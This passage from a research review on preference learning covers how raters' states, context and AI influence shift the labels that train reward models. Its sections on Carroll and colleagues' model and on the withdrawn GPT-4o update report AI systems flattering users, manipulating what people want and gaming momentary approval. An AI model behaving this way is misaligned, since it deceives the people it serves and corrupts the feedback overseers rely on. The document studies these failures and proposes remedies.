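In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so satisfying preferences shouldn't be an AI's basic aim. When a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. They propose that, instead of searching for the right preference to satisfy, an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

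This explains the contrast between lunch and parole better than any rule about preferences does. A judge's role determines what the judge should consider, such as the severity of the crime and the risk of reoffending, and the judge's hunger isn't included. People ordering lunch have no comparable duty. Similarly, if a good assistant should match the length of its answers to the reader's needs, a rater who marks down a detailed answer because she wants to go home has applied the wrong standard.

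But raters still have to apply the standards, and their judgements of whether a standard is met can also be unstable. For example, rewording the PluriHarms request about a reactor changed how harmful people judged it to be. The answers of the people negotiating the standards may also depend on the day and on how the questions are worded. Clear standards may reduce these problems by making it clearer what to look for, but they can't remove them.

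Standards also don't settle every choice. An assistant can meet every reasonable requirement and still have to choose between rhyming couplets and free verse, which depends only on what the reader likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Their proposal therefore works best as a limit on which reasons may affect a label, with preferences used to decide whatever the standards leave open. They present the paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

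### When the AI changes the preference

In the cases so far, the rater's state changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions. Those actions can change the person's state.

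Their simplest example involves Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories until he is shown one, which makes him want more. The first exposure scores −100 points by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. No policy is best by both standards, because the original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories and the converted Bob would want it always to.

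Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the AI. Six of them resemble the candidate answers above.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The AI can manipulate people as long as they approve afterwards |
| The person at the start | The AI can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
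| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path |
| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible version, unanimously | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Of the other two, one makes the AI consider only its immediate effect, and the other forbids it to alter how preferences develop. An AI that considers only its immediate effect can still exploit people, for example with clickbait, and an AI forbidden to influence preferences at all would often be unable to act.

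Relying on the person's starting preferences can also backfire. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the unanimous rule, which lets the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. It closely resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has the same drawback. Their rule leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, and under the unanimous rule the AI does nothing in Bob's case. That seems right for Bob, but a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful because it changes people, including in ways they may resist at first.

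According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF is closest to letting the person judge at the end, because raters score a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Averaging over states isn't safe either if the AI can influence how often each state occurs. A chatbot that tired people out with long answers could increase the share of tired users who prefer brief answers.

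These examples are deliberately small, and they show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The model also assumes we know what would have happened without the AI, which is hard to establish when people use it every day. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of which wishes count. A sceptic could object that an AI system may optimize for approval across millions of conversations, which friends don't do.

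Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and argue that developers should govern how AI shapes preferences over time. They want the resulting changes to be coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These aims are sensible, but an AI that shapes what people want can also shape what they endorse, so reflective endorsement needs some check beyond the person's own approval.

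### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model too eager to please, and began rolling it back three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

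The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, explained that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

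The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of people. The users' momentary approval conflicted with the considered judgement of the testers and, eventually, of OpenAI itself.

This is good evidence that optimizing for immediate approval can produce a model that people reject on reflection. It is weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds, because the people who complained may not have been the users who liked the responses. The ratings also may not have been the only cause. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including some involving memory and newer data, may have combined to cause the problem.

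As a remedy, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people like at first but later find annoying. It would help less when an assistant changes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to soothe a user named Alice's worries about her health, because this satisfies her more in the long run than repeated reminders to eat well. She becomes truly content with her unhealthy diet, although this would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

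## Can a model be made to take context into account?

A model can take context into account fairly well if someone tells it the context. Without that information, a developer can detect that something hidden is affecting the labels, give old labels less weight or treat some labels as errors, but none of this reveals that a rater was tired. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on AI-written contexts and simulated preference changes. No known study has tested any of them on raters whose hunger, mood or tiredness was measured.

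The rater in the earlier example prefers a detailed answer when she is rested, which is 60% of the time, and a brief one when she is tired. An ordinary reward model always predicts a 60% chance that she prefers the detailed answer, which is wrong in both states.

### Giving the model the context

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the judgement into two steps. The model, or someone using it, first chooses a context, and the model then decides which response is better in that context. If someone asks why the sky is blue, the better response is an explanation of how light behaves when the context is "be scientific", and a comparison with a flashlight when the reader is five. They assume that labels vary because raters fill in missing information differently.

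This splits the reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The model's total error is at most the error it would make if it knew the context, plus the amount its estimate changes when it guesses the wrong context. In the earlier example, the detailed answer is worth 5 points less than the brief one to a tired rater and 1 point more to a rested one. Suppose the model estimates these differences as −4.5 and 1.2. If it assumes that a tired rater is rested, it is off by 6.2 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers and 5.7 from assuming the wrong context.

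The inequality holds for any model, so it isn't evidence that the approach works. It shows how the difficulty can move from judging the responses to choosing the context. A very specific context, such as "the preferred response is the brief one", makes the judgement trivial, but the whole problem is then choosing that context.

To test whether models can judge within a context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts that reverse which response is better. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other the pizza industry. The context is either a short criterion, such as using verified nutritional facts, or a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. Because each response wins in one of its two contexts, a model that isn't given the context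 can do no better than chance.

| Judge | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter reward model, context hidden | 51% | 51% |
| The same model, context shown | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, context shown | 90% | 75% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model after training with contexts | 99% | 96% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

The trained model's near-perfect scores overstate its ability, because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote its training examples. On a dataset that another team built, the same training raised accuracy from 68% to 79%, which is probably a better estimate of what developers could expect.

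Guessing the context worked much less well. Chatbot Arena records which responses real users chose, but not why. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, but then the context could have leaked the answer. Guesses about a rater's state would presumably be even worse, because a prompt rarely reveals it.

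Models also fail to use context they are given. Pitis and colleagues instructed reward models to play a game of nonsense and rate at random. Random ratings would match the original labels half the time, but before training with contexts, the 7-billion-parameter model matched them 67% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 81% on another dataset. Training with contexts lowered both figures to about 54%.

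The results are more hopeful for contexts that persist, because a model may be able to infer them from earlier choices. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set as five invented users would, then tried to infer each user's profile from a sample of their choices. The trained model correctly predicted 53% of the choices without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the real profile. If a rater stays tired for a whole shift, a model might be able to infer that from her first few dozen labels, but nobody seems to have tried this, and a run of unusual prompts could produce the same pattern.

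Other researchers try to learn from fewer labels. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) assume in *Context Matters* that context changes how much each feature of an outcome matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. For example, a robot's owner always cares more about safety than speed, but the distance to the stove matters only when the stove is hot. With simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. The method would suit a tired rater who still wants a correct answer but minds length more. It would suit her less if tiredness made her stop checking facts, because that would change her judgement and not just how much length matters to her.

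*MiCRo* (2025) learns several reward functions and uses the context to decide how much weight each gets. It describes its training data from Pitis and colleagues as human-labelled, although GPT-4 Turbo generated it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer a new person's preferences from a few examples in its prompt. It finds, in a theoretical analysis, that choices alone aren't enough to do this correctly and that adding response times solves the problem. Response times are easy to record, but a rater may be slow because she is tired and not because the responses are close, so this solution could fail exactly when the rater's state matters.

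### Notes about the person

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose repeat test was described earlier, used real people's context. One response in each pair was based on notes that combined a profile ChatGPT extracted from the participant's past conversations with recent events the participant added.

To build the reward model, a language model reads ten labelled comparisons at a time and proposes criteria that might explain people's choices. After five rounds, it merges the duplicates. One run produced 12 criteria, three about the use of personal information and nine about the response in general. The system then scores each pair on every criterion, and a logistic regression learns how much weight to give each criterion.

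The researchers tested this model on 291 pairs for which people had a clear preference, using only people whose labels they had not used to train it. It predicted 72.8% of their choices. GPT-5.2 predicted 58.1% when asked directly and 59.6% when given the same kind of criteria without learned weights. Always picking the response without notes would have been right 55.0% of the time.

A fairer baseline is higher. People tended to prefer the response with notes when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 had written the pair, and the one without notes when Gemini 3.1 Pro had. The results for each language model imply that predicting preferences from this pattern alone would score about 64%, well above GPT-5.2 as a judge. The reward model's inputs didn't identify the language model that wrote a pair, but it could use differences in style. Its two largest weights were for the number of headings and the relative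 length of the responses.

The three criteria about personal information still seem to help. Without them, accuracy was 5.8 points lower, at 67.0%, a difference of about 17 of the 291 pairs. The model's confidence was also a fair guide to its accuracy, which reached 88.8% on the quarter of pairs where confidence was highest.

GPT-5.2 as a judge chose the personalized response in 67% of these comparisons, whereas people chose it in 45%. An AI judge that can see someone's context may overestimate how much they want a response to use it. People also liked personalization less when the instructions to personalize were stronger. Under the most aggressive prompt, they preferred the plain response in 49% of comparisons and the personalized one in 35%.

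These notes describe a participant's job, tastes and past month, but not how they felt while comparing the responses. A tired participant and a rested one with the same notes would therefore get the same prediction.

### Do models respond sensibly to a person's state?

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested whether chatbots set a stored preference aside when the situation calls for it. Each of their 1,227 test pairs keeps the user's preference and request the same but changes the situation so that the preference should guide only one of the answers. The situations differ in factors such as the user's physical or emotional state, time, money and company.

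Recognizing the right reply is evidently much easier for models than writing it. Eight recent models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose between four prepared replies, but in only 4% to 18% when they wrote their own. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the replies they wrote followed the preference in both situations. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 18% to 27%.

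Some of these failures are debatable. In one case, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. An AI judge counted this as a failure, though someone that particular about coffee might agree with the advice. GPT-5.5 invented the situations, so the test doesn't show what people in those situations would have wanted.

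Reward models respond to a description of the user's state, but different models can respond in opposite directions. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, gave three reward models the same responses to 127 questions and varied only the description of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.08 and 1.12. Harry and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward model could accidentally determine whether a chatbot learns to favour vulnerable users.

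In Harry and colleagues' own results, the two models that marked down responses to distressed users also marked down responses to confident, ambitious users by almost the same amount (−1.11 and −1.02). The models were probably reacting to the presence of any description rather than to distress. Harry and colleagues also argue that a response should get the same score whoever the user is. That is a strange standard for a reply to someone in distress. GPT-4o wrote these replies without knowing anything about the user, so a lower score could be correct.

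The same paper claims that 74% of the psychological variation in people's writing comes from their state and only 26% from stable traits. It used three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, and GPT-4o filled in personality questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. The 74% includes measurement error as well as state, and the error is probably large, because two ways of extracting the same trait from the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06. The figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much raters' judgements vary.

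*Echo-N1* (2025) goes further and trains a reward for empathy that depends on the user's momentary state, which a model infers from the conversation. Inferring this state is easier to justify for users than for raters, because users often reveal it in what they write, while a rater who only clicks on A or B reveals very little.

### A range of scores in place of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a remedy for hidden context. DPL doesn't need anyone to record the context. It assumes that a response's value varies with something unseen, and it learns a range of possible values for each response.

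The *mean-and-variance* version describes each response with a bell curve that has a centre μ and a spread σ. If the rater preferred A to B, training minimizes

−log Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. A wide spread for either response pulls the predicted choice towards 50%. The *categorical* version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values and learns the probability of each one. It predicts a choice by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A's value is higher, and counting ties as half.

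The categorical version of DPL can reproduce the tired rater's choices among the detailed answer, the brief one and the mediocre third answer, C, which a single score per answer couldn't do. It can give the detailed answer a 60% chance of the highest value and a 40% chance of the lowest, with the brief answer and C fixed in between. The range of values for the detailed answer is then a warning that something is missing from the data.

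Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize such warnings with r², the share of the variation in value that depends on the response itself:

r² = variance of the mean values ÷ (variance of the mean values + average variance within a response)

Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from their earlier experiment should lower r², and it did.

| Labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
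| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

These figures are useful only for comparison. The categorical version gives the harmlessness labels an r² of 0.53, the same as the other version gives the mixed labels, so no particular value of r² indicates a problem. Random mistakes also widen the ranges, and r² can't distinguish their effect from that of tiredness. A developer who knew which shift each label came from could learn more by checking whether r² is higher within each shift than for all shifts together.

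DPL also lets a developer rank responses more cautiously, using the value at the 1st percentile, near the bottom of the range, instead of the mean. A response that some raters love and others consider dangerous then gets a low score.

| Reward model trained on the mixed labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 68% |
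| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 31% | 68% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by low end | 20% | 66% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32% | 66% |
| Categorical, ranked by low end | 13% | 66% |

All of the improvement comes from cautiously ranking responses by the low end of their predicted scores. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both versions of DPL did worse than the ordinary model on these jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the low end cut the categorical version's failure rate to about half the ordinary model's, but helpfulness fell by two points.

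Caution makes sense when an answer might be dangerous. In the tired rater's case, though, it would put the detailed answer last, below even the mediocre one, because that is where she ranks it on her worst days. A chatbot trained this way would give brief answers to everyone, including the rested majority who want detail. Pitis and colleagues make the related objection that a range shows that context matters but not which response suits which context. On their pineapple essays, DPL could do no better than chance.

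A less obvious weakness is that DPL treats the values of two responses as independent, even though tiredness lowers the value of every detailed answer at once. Suppose the rater always prefers one detailed answer to a slightly worse one, and each beats the brief answer 60% of the time. If the brief answer's value is fixed, DPL can predict at most a 76% win rate for the better detailed answer over the worse one (1 − 0.4 × 0.6), because independence implies that 24% of the time the better one falls below the brief answer while the worse one stays above it.

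### Giving old labels less weight

Preferences can also change for good. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, assume that the newest labels are the best guide to what people want now. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each label's contribution to the ordinary DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

Here T is the present, t is when the rater gave the label, h is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. The newest label comes from step T − 1, so its weight is γ⁰ = 1, and a label ten steps older has a weight of γ¹⁰.

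| Steps older than the newest label | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Discounting older labels more quickly leaves less data to learn from. Over a long period, the weights add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so a discount of γ = 0.95 is equivalent to 20 steps of full-weight labels, and a discount of 0.7 to only about three.

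Son and colleagues simulated every change of preference in their tests. In one test, the reward model PairRM chose the preferred responses for the early part of 100 time steps, and another, ArmoRM, chose them for the rest. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO on the new preferences. In another test, survey answers shifted gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO was over 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. It did no worse than ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same.

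The size of these gains depends on knowing how quickly to discount older data. For one set of experiments, the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the switch, which a company wouldn't know in advance. They also tried adding the time step to the prompt, but this made no meaningful difference. Adding a line about the rater's state might fail too. However, one likely reason the time step didn't help is that the model was tested on a time step it had never seen in training, whereas "tired" would appear in both training and testing.

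Discounting older labels makes sense when a rater has learned something or changed her mind, because her old answers no longer reflect her preferences, but not when her mood comes and goes. The rater from the previous section is tired from Monday to Wednesday and rested on Thursday and Friday. Suppose every working week is the same, she labels the same pair once a day, and the discount applies per working day.

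| Training data end on | Predicted preference for detail, γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 37% | 21% |
| Friday | 43% | 61% |

Without a discount, the long-run figure is 40%. With the steeper discount, whether the model favors brief or detailed answers depends on the day the company stopped collecting labels. The effect of Wednesday's tiredness is wrongly treated as a new preference, and by Friday the data from tired days has lost much of its weight, even though tired days will return on Monday.

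*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative system that keeps two records of each user, one for lasting preferences and one for the current conversation. A passing mood can then change the short-term record without erasing the long-term one. The system learns from the user's next message, treating a complaint or a repeated instruction as negative feedback and a message with neither as positive feedback. Tiredness can distort this signal too, since a tired user may put up with a poor answer because complaining takes effort.

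### Treating some labels as errors

*When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI 2026) makes the opposite assumption about why labels vary, namely that the rater has a true preference and something external, such as a distraction, sometimes reverses the label. The labels then follow the formula given earlier for random flips, except that the chance of a flip, ε, differs from pair to pair.

The method, flipping-aware DPO, trains the language model on this formula while a second, much simpler model estimates ε for each pair. That estimate depends on the length of the responses, the predictability of their text and the gap between their current scores. A label with an estimated flip chance of 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, training pushes the model towards the response that the rater rejected.

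The paper's simulations show large benefits. The researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and tested the trained models on the original labels.

| Model and share of labels flipped | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, 0% | 68% | 73% |
| Pythia, 20% | 59% | 70% |
| Pythia, 40% | 52% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, 40% | 65% | 79% |

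Flipping four labels in ten did almost no harm, but this result is suspicious because the researchers created the flips with the same kind of formula that their method uses to find them. They reversed every label whose calculated flip chance passed a threshold. They made the task harder by letting their method see only the lengths, but errors that follow a neat rule are still far easier to find than those a tired person makes. With no added flips, the small model's accuracy improved but its responses did not beat the starting model's any more often, so the method has yet to show much benefit on naturally occurring errors.

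The mathematical guarantees have a related gap, because they show that the method can recover the true preferences if it knows the flip chances, or the flip chances if it knows the true preferences. In practice it has to learn both together. If the rater picks the detailed answer 60% of the time, she might always prefer detail and have 40% of her labels flipped, prefer it 60% of the time with no flips, or always prefer brevity and have 60% flipped. Only the pattern across many pairs can favour one of these explanations, and only if flips depend on the chosen features.

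Tiredness probably doesn't fit that pattern, because it pushes labels in one direction, toward the shorter response. The method measures how much two responses differ in length but not which one is longer. It could therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths are far apart, but not which response the errors favour. When the shorter response is better anyway, a tired rater makes no error by choosing it, yet the method may rate her label as just as unreliable as when the longer one is better.

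A milder way to model error is to vary how random the rater's choices are. In the usual formula, a factor β multiplies the difference in scores, and a lower β brings every choice closer to a coin toss. Most earlier work used one value of β for everyone or one per rater. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the context and the response. This would help with a rater who becomes careless when tired, but not with one whose preference reverses, because no positive value of β turns a preference for detail into a preference for brevity.

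### Correcting how each rater uses the scale

Some disagreement in scores comes from habit. One person's 60 is another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper for a workshop at ICML, assumes that each rater converts the reward model's score r into a rating with a straight line:

rating = α × r + β + random error

In this formula, β is the rater's general generosity and α is how strongly their ratings respond to quality. Fitting a line to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's values towards the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² ÷ (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose τ² is 100 and a rater seems 20 points more generous than average. If V is 300 because she has rated very little, the weight is 0.25 and the method treats her as 5 points more generous. If V is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the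 method treats her as 16 points more generous.

On ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, this method cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or 8.6%. Giving each rater their own line with no adjustment cut it by 7.0%. Most of the method's gain came from correcting for raters' generosity, which reduced the error by 7.5% without any correction to the slope. The method made predictions worse for raters with around three ratings and began to help at five. Overall, it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

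Raj then fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on the last fifth. The improvement was still 7.6%, so generosity seems fairly stable over the data collection period. This is some of the better evidence that part of the variation between raters comes from lasting habits.

However, the correction can't change which response scores higher, because a rising straight line keeps scores in the same order. Raj proves that accuracy on pairs therefore stays the same, and it was 68.3% with and without the correction. Raj also reports that relabelling pairs with the corrected scores and retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.9 points. It is hard to see how the correction produced this gain, since by his own theorem the uncorrected scores would normally have put each rater's responses in the same order.

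This method could help if tiredness made the rater score every response ten points lower and the developer treated her late shifts as a different rater's work. It would not help if tiredness changed which response she preferred.

### The tired rater under each method

The methods reach quite different conclusions from the same rater's labels.

| Method | What it does with her labels | What it needs besides the labels | What researchers tested it on |
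|---|---|---|---|
| Context as an input | Prefers detail when told she is rested and brevity when told she is tired | Her state, or a good guess at it | Contexts written by GPT-4 Turbo; people's notes about themselves |
| A range of scores | Marks the detailed answer as uncertain, and avoids it if used cautiously | Nothing | Labels that mixed two criteria |
| Discounting old labels | Follows her most recent state | Dates | Simulated changes of preference |
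| Flip correction | Usually treats the rarer choice as an error | Nothing | Simulated flips |
| Per-rater calibration | Leaves the order of the answers unchanged | Rater IDs and numerical scores | Real ratings, without any measure of state |

Only the first method can learn both of her preferences, but it also requires information about her state. The other methods can work with data companies already store, but they require deciding in advance what the variation means. Discounting treats it as a change of mind, and flip correction treats it as a mistake. If that interpretation is wrong, the method will remove a real preference.

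Recording a rater's state would also let a developer decide later which of her judgments should count. A reward model trained with "rested" or "tired" as an input can later score every response as a rested rater would. If tired users turn out to want brief answers, the developer can set the input to "tired" for them without collecting new labels. But a tired rater who wants to go home may judge responses differently from a tired user who wants help, so the developer would need to check this with users.

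Telling the model whether a rater was rested or tired works only if rested and tired raters judge the same kinds of prompt. If the late shift gets all the questions about self-harm, the model can't separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the topic. The developer should also check that the model uses the input, since many models didn't follow the instruction to rate at random. A simple way is to score the same responses twice, changing only the word "rested" to "tired", and compare the change in scores with the difference between rested and tired raters' own labels.

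## How can feedback be collected so that context distorts it less?

Most methods for making a model sensitive to context need information that preference datasets rarely contain, such as repeated questions, timestamps or records of how tired raters were. Collecting it needn't cost much, since a developer who spends 5% of a labelling budget on repeated questions can estimate test–retest agreement to within about four percentage points. Developers can also improve labels by changing what raters know when they judge. The best evidence for this comes from people who rated advice after learning how it turned out. There is little evidence that asking raters to think harder makes their answers more stable. AI raters are also sensitive to context, in their own ways.

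### What each check detects

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair again, days later | Answers that change for any reason | Why they changed, or errors that recur |
| The same pair in different words | Sensitivity to wording | Whether the two versions really mean the same |
| The same pair in reverse order | A habit of favouring one position | Habits unrelated to position |
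| A "no preference" option | Pairs on which the rater has no view | Whether the rater is undecided or in a hurry |
| Strength of preference | Which labels are likely to change | Confident mistakes |
| Time, shift and rater state | Whether changes follow tiredness, hunger or the date | Influences that nobody recorded |

Reversing the order of the responses works best when other pairs repeat in their original order. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand response will agree with herself every time a pair repeats in the same order, and never when the responses are swapped. Using both kinds of repeat separates this habit from ordinary inconsistency.

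Rewording is harder to interpret because people can disagree about whether two versions are equivalent, as with the PluriHarms requests about a reactor. When Ghafouri and colleagues reworded prompts only slightly in a small follow-up survey, about 13% of raters still gave inconsistent scores.

A "no preference" option keeps some random choices out of the data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged the two responses about the same in 148 of 821 comparisons (18%). But raters can also use the option to rush, as some online participants did in a pilot for *Form + Function* (2019), a study of product design, by repeatedly selecting "no choice". Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would help, since two excellent answers should be treated differently from two incomprehensible ones.

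Asking people how strongly they prefer a response identifies fragile labels, but discarding those labels can remove much of the data. The memory study kept only strong preferences for its reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. A developer could instead keep the slight preferences and give them less weight, especially since they probably include many of the close comparisons that are hardest to learn from other data.

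Storing timestamps takes no effort, and asking raters at the end of a session whether they are hungry or tired takes a few seconds. Raters who fear losing work have a reason to claim they feel fine, so their answers should go to researchers, not to whoever assigns shifts.

Developers can also look for contradictions without repeating any question. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this property, transitivity, as a measure of one rater's consistency. Someone who flips a coin for all three pairs will contradict herself a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers form a cycle. However, this check would miss the tired rater from earlier sections. She has one consistent ranking when rested and another when tired, so her answers never form a cycle if she judges all three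 pairs in one sitting.

### Consistent answers to a different question

None of these checks would catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for this, including interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which compares groups with similar overall scores to find items on which they diverge. Such divergence suggests that the groups read those items differently. A simpler version would be to have raters score "informative" and "supportive" separately on a sample of responses, then check which score better predicts each rater's judgement of "helpful".

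Written reasons can also show when raters have interpreted the task in an unintended way. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explained their preferences in about 100 words on average, and the researchers could check whether the explanations referred to the qualities in the guidelines. Reasons are not conclusive, though, since many of Wu's raters readily justified responses they had rejected. Writing 100 words also takes far longer than clicking A or B, so it makes more sense to collect reasons for only a sample of labels.

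Consistency checks can also miss a shared error. If a whole team works at night and judges the repeated pairs at night, its answers may match because everyone is tired both times.

### What a small set of repeats buys

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every label would be expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgements. If the developer uses them all on new pairs, each pair gets one label and there is no measure of stability. If the developer uses 5% of them to repeat labels, 9,500 pairs are labelled and 500 of those get a second label from the same rater.

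If p is the rate of matching answers and n the number of repeats, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

With 500 repeats and the memory study's agreement rate of 68%, the margin is 4.1 percentage points.

| Judgements spent on repeats | New pairs | Margin of error for agreement | Increase in random error from having fewer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | No estimate | 0% |
| 100 | 9,900 | ±9.1 points | 0.5% |
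| 500 | 9,500 | ±4.1 points | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | ±2.9 points | 5.4% |

The last column assumes that random error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, as it does for a simple average. On that assumption, collecting 500 repeats instead of new pairs increases random error very little. The margin of error widens a little if some raters are more consistent than others. It becomes 4.9 points with 50 raters, ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same rater.

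Five hundred repeats are too few to show whether tiredness causes the changes. If half the repeats took place in the same rater state as the original label and half in a different one, agreement would have to differ by about 12 points to give an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,400 repeats in each group, or 28% of the whole budget. A company that labels millions of pairs could easily collect that many, but a small academic project probably couldn't.

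Ten repeats per rater are also too few to identify the unreliable raters. If all 50 raters had a true self-agreement rate of 68%, about nine of them would repeat their original answer on five or fewer of the ten, and about six would do so on nine or more. These differences would be due to chance, so they would give a developer no reason to dismiss the nine or reward the six.

With more data on each rater, self-agreement can be useful. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, describe software that plans how to distribute items among raters, including items that people label twice. It then estimates each rater's reliability as

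α × agreement with themselves + (1 − α) × average agreement with others

and rescales the results so that the average is 1. In one text classification project, using these scores with α = 0.5 raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy across categories, from 0.691 to 0.740. Scores based on self-agreement alone also helped. In another project, the team replaced an unreliable rater, and agreement between raters rose from 0.396 to 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second result says little about accuracy, because removing the person who disagrees most will usually raise agreement. For preference labels, α should probably be high, since a rater with stable but unusual tastes agrees with herself and not with others.

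### Teaching raters how to judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people turn what they want into a choice. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and one for most moves. They then compared pairs of clips from the game, most of them three moves long.

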